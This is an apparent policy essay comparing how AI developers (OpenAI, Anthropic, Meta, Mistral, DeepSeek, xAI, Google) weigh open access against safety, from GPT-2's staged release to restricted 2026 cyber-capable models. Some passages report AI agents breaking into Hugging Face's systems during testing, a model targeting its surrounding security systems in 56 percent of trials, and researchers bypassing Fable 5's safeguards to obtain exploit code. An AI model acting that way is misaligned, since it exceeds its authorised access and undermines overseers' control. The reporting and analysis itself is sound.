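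They also point to Anthropic's interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted, five days before Amodei's statement was in the news, that companies with closed models stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open ones. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote in a post that The Next Web quoted that the companies missing from the letter were far more interesting than the ones that signed. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition and that this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban is decent evidence for that, because one would have helped Anthropic directly.

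A harder problem for Anthropic is that its own early argument supports giving outside researchers model weights. In a footnote to *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that effective safety research on large models takes more than hosted access, and that for some of the work a laboratory has to develop the models itself. If so, outside researchers who can only send requests to Claude can't do much of the research that Anthropic considers most important, and they could do more of it with the weights. Anthropic can answer that the risk of misuse outweighs this benefit for its strongest models, but that argument is weaker for models several years old. Amodei calls harmless open models a public good but doesn't offer to contribute one.

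Still, Anthropic has been fairly consistent. It never promised to give its technology away, so it breaks no such promise by restricting particular models. Restricting access damages Anthropic's credibility less than OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic promised less.

### Meta's change of course, and partial return

Meta is an older company and had no founding promise about AI. Its closest equivalent is an open letter that Zuckerberg published in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, then its best language model. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them, and that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that Meta could release its models openly because its business did not depend on selling access to them.

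A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't say which concerns or what would make a model too dangerous to open-source.

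He was clearer about what kind of sharing he wanted. He wrote that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output", while Meta would give each person a superintelligence to use for their own goals. This puts people's own use of the technology ahead of sharing the wealth it produces, which is close to the reverse of Sutskever's view in 2016.

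Meta launched its next big model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

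Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that some of Meta's largest new models would stay proprietary. Meta argued that it still reached more people than its rivals because it offers AI for free in WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Like OpenAI, Meta had come to measure access by how many people use its service.

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning at much greater length in August, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that safety comes from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have superintelligent agents that check one another. He thought the most dangerous scenario was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even for responsible reasons. He also rejected the idea that better technology could make a single superintelligence benevolent to everyone, because people want different things.

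In Zuckerberg's view, access and safety hardly conflict, because spreading AI widely makes it safe. But he allowed for exceptions. He wanted the government to receive unfinished versions of new models so it could repair critical systems before the public got the models. He urged humility about biological and chemical weapons because there is little history to go on, and wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

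Zuckerberg would release first and tighten after harm, which reverses the order of Altman's rule from April, under which OpenAI restricts a model first and relaxes its limits as evidence comes in. Zuckerberg's order can work for a hosted model, which Meta can change or switch off, but it works badly for open weights. By the time a harmful example appears, the people who caused it have the model and will keep it, so Meta could only be more careful with its next model. This could be tolerable for cyberattacks, where many small harms may come before a large one, but it is much harder to accept for a pathogen, because the first example could be catastrophic.

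The timing of the essay was also awkward. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days earlier.

In the essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models, giving as his reason that Meta's new AI division was now "up and running". That reason is odd, because a year earlier he had cited safety as the reason for being selective, and he didn't report that Meta had examined those concerns and found them manageable. He also wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable", which would explain why a company keeps its best model closed at least as well as safety would.

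### What Meta opened in 2026

Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay. It also promised to release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

The stronger model took a little over nine weeks. On October 15 the company published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that this was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta already had a Muse Spark 1.3 by then. Lambert estimated that the safety training lowered the model's score on a leading index of capability by about one point. If so, Meta made an open model somewhat safer with little loss of capability.

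Three days before that, Meta had launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Software developers could pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers, but only subscribers to Meta's coding tool could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta said in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that Muse Wonder would soon come to its consumer app, starting with subscribers, and that the company would use it to develop specialized models for everyone else.

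The public can download Muse Spark Open, which is a step or two behind Meta's best model, but its size limits who can run it. It has 816 billion parameters. Meta advertises that it runs "on your desktop", which means on two top-end Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will use it through a company that hosts it.

According to Lambert's summary, the license requires a company with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model. Everyone must accept a list of forbidden uses and display the words "Built with Muse" on their products. The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it. Internal research is allowed. Lambert expects that many developers will ignore these terms and that Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. The rules on misuse therefore look like a weak safeguard, since the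 people most likely to misuse the model probably won't care about its license.

Meta's evidence on safety is thin for a release it can't take back. The company said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework and showed "strong safeguards" across the risks it measured. It published detailed results in a model card, a short technical description, but released the weights before publishing the full evaluation report. Meta also recommends in the card that anyone deploying the model add further guardrails, which a malicious user will not do. None of this shows that the model is dangerous. Stronger Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had been available since the summer, so Meta may have added little to anyone's ability to do harm.

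Zuckerberg proposed one check that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had when they made their early promises. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker. This is a real concession, although Zuckerberg controls the company and so has a large say in choosing its directors. The criteria can also change. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is already in its second version and has been renamed once, provides for a review at least once a year.

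### Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI

Some younger companies made open weights part of their identity from the beginning. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and anyone could download and modify its first model. By February 2024 the company was also selling hosted access to a stronger model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not release. Companies commonly use open models to attract developers and closed ones to earn revenue. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 and its benchmark scores, but Lambert noted mid-month that it had not yet released the weights.

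DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company would not close its models. He said openness was more a matter of culture than of business, because it earns respect and attracts talented people. DeepSeek kept to this in January 2025 by publishing the weights of R1, the reasoning model that later led Altman to reconsider what OpenAI gives away. In Lambert's comparison, Meta's open model of October 2026 performs about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Liang's reasons explain why an ambitious laboratory would publish a good model, but they don't help much in deciding whether to publish a dangerous one, since a laboratory seeking respect and talented recruits would have the same reasons to publish it.

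Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in March 2024 it opened its first model, Grok-1, a few weeks after he had sued OpenAI for abandoning openness. In February 2025 he said xAI would open each model once its successor was mature. He expected to do this for Grok 2 within a few months, and xAI released the weights in August, somewhat later than he had suggested.

A rule like Musk's has some appeal because the company can earn money from its newest model while everyone else gets the previous one, and outsiders can easily check whether it has kept its word. But a model's age is a poor guide to its danger. When models were weak, a year-old model was nearly always harmless. A model that can find serious software flaws by itself can still do so a year later, and whether that matters depends on how much software people have repaired in the meantime.

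### Google DeepMind's limits on use

DeepMind's founders were more concerned with what the technology's owner could do with it than with who could have it. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained an ethics board and a ban on military use. Two years later, Hassabis warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, which fits this approach.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying post, which cited global competition for leadership in AI as a reason and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI had also cited competition, in its case among companies, when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Developers seem able to use competition to justify becoming either more closed or less restrained, which is a reason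 to be wary of it as an explanation.

Google also signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, while keeping its strongest Gemini models on its own servers. Google gave up little by signing, because the letter was a request that the US government not restrict open models and did not oblige Google to publish any.

| Developer | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits for humanity, with no promise of use or weights | Sells hosted access; wants safety tests for all capable models |
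| Meta | Open weights are the safer course (2024) | Opens some models and keeps its strongest closed (2026) |
| Mistral | Open weights | Large 4 announced, weights pending in mid-October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Will not close its models (2024) | V4.1 Flash performs about as well as Meta's open model |
| xAI | Opens each model once its successor is mature | Opened Grok 2 in August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | No military use (2014) | Google drops its pledge against AI for weapons (2025) |

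### Who ranks, who redefines and who sets conditions

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, most clearly ranked caution above access. It planned to release nothing until it had built its only product, a safe superintelligence. The founders argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. In the meantime, the public would have no access and would have to trust a private company to share the result.

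DeepSeek comes closest to ranking openness first, though its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was comparing openness with profit, not with danger. Mistral has more often made decisions about openness for commercial reasons.

Meta redefines both promises. Zuckerberg treats wide distribution as the main source of safety, and Meta counts anyone who uses its apps as having access. Defining access this way makes the safety argument much less convincing. If safety depends on many people holding power that no company can take away, a free assistant inside WhatsApp provides little safety, because Meta can change or withdraw it at any time. Open weights would provide more, but Meta withholds them for its best models.

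Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have all attached conditions to access. Anyone can check whether Musk's conditions are met, but they have nothing to do with danger. DeepMind's conditions limited what Google could do with the technology, and Google later loosened its own rules. Anthropic's conditions are the most closely related to the risks that worry people, since they concern what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They are also the hardest for an outsider to verify, which is presumably why Amodei wants the testing to be mandatory.

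## What have staged releases shown, from GPT-2 to the models of 2026?

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continues the text a user gives it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used stricter versions of the method for models that can break into computers. Staging the releases gave researchers and defenders some useful time, but defenders have fixed software flaws much more slowly than they have found them. The developers also decided alone when to move to the next stage, until the US government stepped in.

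### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters, or weights, came out in February, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI delayed releasing the larger GPT-2 models. OpenAI feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email, or fill social media with automated abuse. Larger models generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI wanted to learn from each size before releasing the next. It also hoped people would use the time to become more skeptical of what they read.

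Four research groups studied GPT-2 with OpenAI during the delay. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognize its writing. The partnership agreements took a lot of negotiation, which was manageable with four partners but would be much harder with hundreds.

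At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and picked the three or four most readable of every 20 stories. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75 percent, statistically similar to real Times articles. The selection inflated these figures. In a second study without it, the full model improved on the 774-million version by less than that version had improved on the 355-million one. So once OpenAI released the 774-million version in August, most of the persuasive power it was worried about was already public.

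Detectors built to tell GPT-2's writing from human writing were less accurate than OpenAI needed. A simple one, which would have scored 50 percent by guessing, was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest. A better one reached about 95 percent, but OpenAI had estimated in August 2019 that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Among a million human-written posts, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent would flag 50,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

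A determined user could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method fell from about 84 percent to 76 percent. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned each ideology fairly quickly.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums where people organize disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing the model but no sign that anyone was doing so. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk mostly to press coverage and noted that the people involved showed little technical understanding. They added that they couldn't see what sophisticated criminals or governments were doing, and that several governments had experimented with language models. The monitoring therefore provided better evidence about amateurs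 than about the people most capable of doing harm.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the model OpenAI was still withholding. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Students at Brown University disagreed and published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Their release alone was enough to make a similar model public.

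OpenAI released the full model in November, although the results on persuasion and detection by then were, if anything, a reason for more caution, as it had said in August. It had found little misuse and many good uses, such as completing code and correcting grammar. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that secrecy no longer worked because motivated people could build the model themselves.

### Was the caution a mistake?

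Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while withholding the full version. One AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release it.

The critics had a point about the demonstration, since a company that wants to avoid attention doesn't usually show its work to the press first. OpenAI's own findings also support the critics, because the coverage seems to have caused most of the talk of misuse. OpenAI probably enjoyed the attention, but it was probably worried too. A stunt wouldn't have required nine months of tests and four outside partners, and OpenAI published results that made its own detectors look inadequate.

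In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different explanation. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that in such a world the only way to prepare is to treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had treated GPT-2. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the second author of the 2019 report, replied that "none of it" had rested on that idea. The report supports him, since its reasons for withholding the larger models are fake news, impersonation and spam, dangers that don't depend on how AGI arrives.

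Brundage also said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. A year later Altman also traced iterative deployment back to GPT-2, but he disagreed with Brundage about whether OpenAI had been right to worry, calling the concern misplaced.

Brundage has the better argument, although he is defending his own work. OpenAI couldn't know in February 2019 what people would do with the model, and waiting had fairly minor downsides, because researchers had the smaller versions and got the full one within the year. Nobody did much harm with GPT-2, but that is weak evidence against the caution, because the model was not very capable and drifted into nonsense after several coherent paragraphs.

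He worried more about the burden of proof. He argued that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, it will "just keep shipping" unless it sees overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly warned against concluding that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation, which it had feared from GPT-2, as a critical risk.

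Releasing one finished model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, also differs in practice from releasing a series of new models. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. The four sizes of GPT-2 fit that description fairly well, but a new model that can do something its predecessor couldn't do at all fits it badly, because people learn little about the new danger from using the old model.

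### Claude in 2022 and OpenAI's open weights in 2025

Anthropic kept the first Claude private in 2022 because it feared that a strong chatbot would speed up the race among developers, whereas OpenAI's concern with GPT-2 had been what users would do with it. Anthropic therefore had less reason to release Claude gradually, since even a small public demonstration could have spurred its rivals.

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about the same race that autumn and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Willison (2026) quotes an email of October 1, 2022, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", because he thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Altman therefore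 valued open weights, which normally spread power, partly as a way to keep competitors out.

OpenAI didn't follow through for almost three years. On January 31, 2025, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though not everyone at the company agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans in a post for an open language model, "our first since GPT-2" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI published the weights of the resulting pair of models, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

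OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and watched for misuse. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers tried to produce the misuse themselves by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. They then compared the altered model with other companies' open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

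Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it didn't advance far beyond them. OpenAI took this as grounds for publishing the weights.

For a release that OpenAI couldn't take back, this was a better test than watching forums, and it accounted for users who remove the safeguards. But the researchers could only try the methods they had in 2025, while an attacker can keep the model and wait for better methods.

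If each release adds only a little to what is already public, each looks acceptable when compared with other open models and then becomes the baseline for the next. A long series of small additions could still put a very dangerous model in everyone's hands. Comparing a model with a fixed level of danger therefore seems more important than comparing it with rivals, but only if the company doesn't move that level.

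### Restricted access in 2026

By 2026 the strongest models could do things that nobody had worried about with GPT-2, and developers released some of these models only to selected users.

| Release | Who got access first | Stated ground | How long | US government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more | A head start for defenders | April to June, when partners could move to Mythos 5 | Worked with Anthropic before the June expansion |
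| Claude Mythos 5 | Partners in Project Glasswing | Strong hacking skills with fewer safeguards | From June; its successor was still restricted in November | Forced a suspension, then approved some US users |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorized security testing | Preview from May | Advised OpenAI on its approach |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners | Government pressure | Until July 9 | Pressed for the delay and cleared the release |
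| Astra's advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers | OpenAI's "Critical" rating | From September | OpenAI planned tests with agencies |

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. The organizations it added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

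Outsiders could read about Mythos Preview but not try it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. InfoQ (2026) noted that commenters on Reddit asked whether this was hype and brought up GPT-2. The comparison is fair on incentives, since both companies drew attention by describing a model they had withheld from the public. But the evidence was much stronger in 2026, because Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find real software flaws, while OpenAI could only point to what people might do with GPT-2.

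In June Anthropic changed what it withheld by releasing the same model as Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate programs called classifiers send some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Customers also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps business users' data for 30 days to look for attacks.

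This improved access. Under the April arrangement, someone who wanted the strongest model to write ordinary software could not use it, because it could also write an attack. Withholding functions instead of whole models avoids that, as long as the classifiers work.

### The government steps in

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States (Kahn, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone for about two and a half weeks.

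The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is also a Glasswing partner. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down. When Anthropic repeated the test, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including some of its smallest, could write the same exploit code.

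If that's right, the order did little for security, because anyone who wanted to do what Amazon's researchers had done could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it described a test that others could repeat, and it reported that the government's own testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

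Anthropic got its models back partly by training a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. That is a much broader test than whether a model helps hackers, and it's hard to know what would fail it.

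OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that the administration pressed the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to selected partners, made changes that Altman didn't specify, and released it to the public on July 9 after getting approval. Altman said he welcomed government testing if the process is "understandable, fair and quick".

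In the summer of 2026 the government, instead of the developer, judged whether a model was ready for release. But it didn't publish a standard, so the public couldn't check its decision, just as it couldn't check Anthropic's. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. That seems like the right demand, since clear procedures would help the public check decisions like the June order.

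### OpenAI's vetted users, and Astra

OpenAI built its restrictions around the user's identity. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access and compares how each handles a request for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help. A verified defender gets the code for use in a test environment, but can't have the model attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, will also attack a live system for users whom OpenAI has vetted more strictly.

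Vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly get fewer refusals, and OpenAI says the model isn't meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. This makes it easier to widen access gradually, but the scheme depends on OpenAI correctly judging who users are and whether they have permission to attack the systems they name. Someone who steals a vetted user's account gets that user's privileges, which is presumably why OpenAI required stronger account security from individual members using its most permissive models.

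On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the highest level of danger in the company's safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

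By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it found two such flaws in a browser component and used them in an attack. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra soon. The model's most advanced hacking functions would go first to testers and then to Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders.

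Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts in OpenAI's test to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for a version of GPT-5.6. Roughly one attempt in 12 still got past the model itself, so OpenAI is relying heavily on other layers that can stop such attempts, including classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these layers could also stop legitimate tasks unrelated to security.

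Google restricted a leading model too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its main index on October 28, when only selected users had access. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, Carbon also outperformed Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on a test of business tasks. Restricting the whole model therefore withholds a great deal that has nothing to do with dangerous abilities such as hacking.

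### Did defenders get a head start?

Anthropic argued for Glasswing on the grounds that defenders should have time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models, which it expected attackers to have within six to 12 months of June 2026. Defenders need to fix flaws as well as find them in that time, because attackers could still find any flaw left unfixed.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck, a security firm, had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a discouraging repair rate of about 4 percent, seven months after Glasswing began.

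The ledger may undercount repairs, because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it without telling Anthropic. Large companies seem to have managed much better than volunteers who maintain free software and can't hire people to read hundreds of reports. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft, one of the launch partners, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume.

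So the head start has helped organizations with enough staff to use it a lot, and everyone else much less. Giving more organizations access would add reports to a backlog that is already growing. Anthropic recognized this in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It had given $4 million to open-source security organizations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model. That balance looks wrong if the main constraint is fixing flaws rather than finding them.

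The argument for giving defenders a head start depends on their being ready when it ends. At this rate many won't be ready, though that doesn't make the restriction a mistake.

### The strongest models stay inside a few companies

The main objection to restricted access is that the developer can still use a model it withholds from the public. This objection applies even when the danger is real. As models become more capable, the case for restricting them gets stronger, but the company that keeps them also gains a greater advantage.

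Anthropic announced in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and had found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they studied. On the same day, it released Fable 5 to the public, with most biology and chemistry questions routed to a weaker model. The safety reason was sound, since a model that helps design a virus to carry gene therapy might also help design a dangerous one. But many university laboratories would have wanted the tool that Anthropic reserved for itself and a few others.

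Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for people developing AI, and at first it planned to hide the limit, so that users wouldn't know when a weaker model was answering. It backed down after complaints, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A hidden limit would have been worse than an open refusal, because a researcher could have mistaken the weaker model's failures for the limits of the technology.

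Governments also have access that the public lacks. According to a Financial Times report cited in the same newsletter, the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. If the report is correct, at least one government was using the model for attack while Anthropic ran a program it presented as a head start for defenders. People in other countries have good reason to see that as a concentration of power, whatever they think of the agency's targets.

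A developer can end hosted access for reasons that have little to do with a model's capabilities. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that Musk's company SpaceX had acquired. It proposed cutting off existing models on November 12 and refused to supply future ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a lack of trust. Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had broken OpenAI's terms of service, and OpenAI wrote that Astra made it more important to know how customers used its models.

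That's a legitimate concern, and OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, competes with OpenAI, and Musk was suing OpenAI. The developers who used Cursor had broken no rules. Whatever part safety played in the decision, OpenAI could end their access through Cursor, which it could not have done if they had downloaded the model's weights.

Defenders of restricted access can reasonably reply that the restrictions are narrower than they sound. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 versions, are again the same underlying model, and they scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research. Access has also become easier. Security teams and biologists can now apply through standing programs, whereas in April Anthropic picked its partners, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did.

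Another reply is that the realistic alternative was often no access at all. Anthropic defended Fable 5's very broad limits on biology by writing that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to let more harmless questions through. Most users were clearly better off getting the model sooner with broad limits than waiting for precise ones.

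These replies deal well with the public's use of AI but not with who controls it. A scientist who applies for access still needs the company's approval, and a lower price doesn't give anyone a say in the company's decisions. The replies also don't address the period before release, when only the company has the model.

That period can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems without any misuse by the public. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed certain larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on August 28. It later built a test with similar opportunities, in which a version of GPT-5.6 without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra did so in none.

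Restricting release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. A cautious developer also has to introduce its own use of a model in stages, and after July OpenAI began to do that with isolated test environments and constant monitoring. Outsiders had much less chance to judge those internal steps than with GPT-2, when anyone could study the sizes already released and several groups built their own.

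### Withholding a discovery

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms from the public. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

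Five days earlier Anthropic had published four papers on the newer kind of cryptography, including a new method of attack. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack didn't break the US standards. The two decisions suggest a sensible rule of publishing when the systems people use remain safe and staying silent when they might not. Similarly, security researchers have long told software companies about flaws before telling the public.

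Cryptography makes this harder, because replacing it can take years. A software company can often repair one flaw in days, but a weakness in a shared algorithm remains a risk until banks, governments and websites have all changed their systems. Meanwhile, outsiders can't tell whether the systems they rely on are affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, and the Financial Times had to rely on its own sources to report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance depends on.

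Britain's cybersecurity agency provided some outside confirmation, saying the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. But it had learned of the discovery from the US government, so even a close ally depended on Washington to tell it.

Withholding the methods still seems right, since publishing them would help attackers immediately but most defenders only after a long migration. It is less certain how long withholding them will delay attackers. OpenAI concluded that withholding GPT-2 no longer worked once other groups could build the model themselves. In this case, two companies had made such discoveries separately before either said anything in public, so a third may soon do the same.

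## What does the stop-and-assist clause require?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can't stop a rival from building a similar one. OpenAI addressed that problem with the two-sentence stop-and-assist clause in its Charter, where it made the unusual promise to yield to a rival.

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI would stop competing with and assist only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and it doesn't define either adjective. "Value-aligned" presumably means sharing the Charter's main aim, that AGI should benefit everyone. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all say they want the same, so on that reading they would qualify. But the phrase could also mean sharing OpenAI's views on how to reach that aim, and then almost nobody would qualify.

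"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and people who worry a lot about safety can still build something dangerous. As written, the clause also covers a rival project that is careful but somewhat less careful than OpenAI. That makes sense if the race is the main danger, because one fairly careful project may be safer than two very careful ones racing each other.

The rival must come "close to building AGI before we do". This could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is still far away, or just that it looks likely to finish first. The difference matters when the two projects are about equally close to AGI. OpenAI would not have to stop and assist under the narrower first reading, although this is the kind of race the clause is supposed to prevent.

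OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't settle what counts as close, either. A system might outperform people at most office work but still be years away from repairing a roof. Whether it is close to doing "most economically valuable work" depends on how you count the work.

OpenAI gives one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but says only that this "might" be a "typical" condition, so the example doesn't bind it. OpenAI doesn't say whose forecast would count, and sensible people could easily estimate the chance at 30 percent or 70 percent from the same evidence. "Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely, which is harder.

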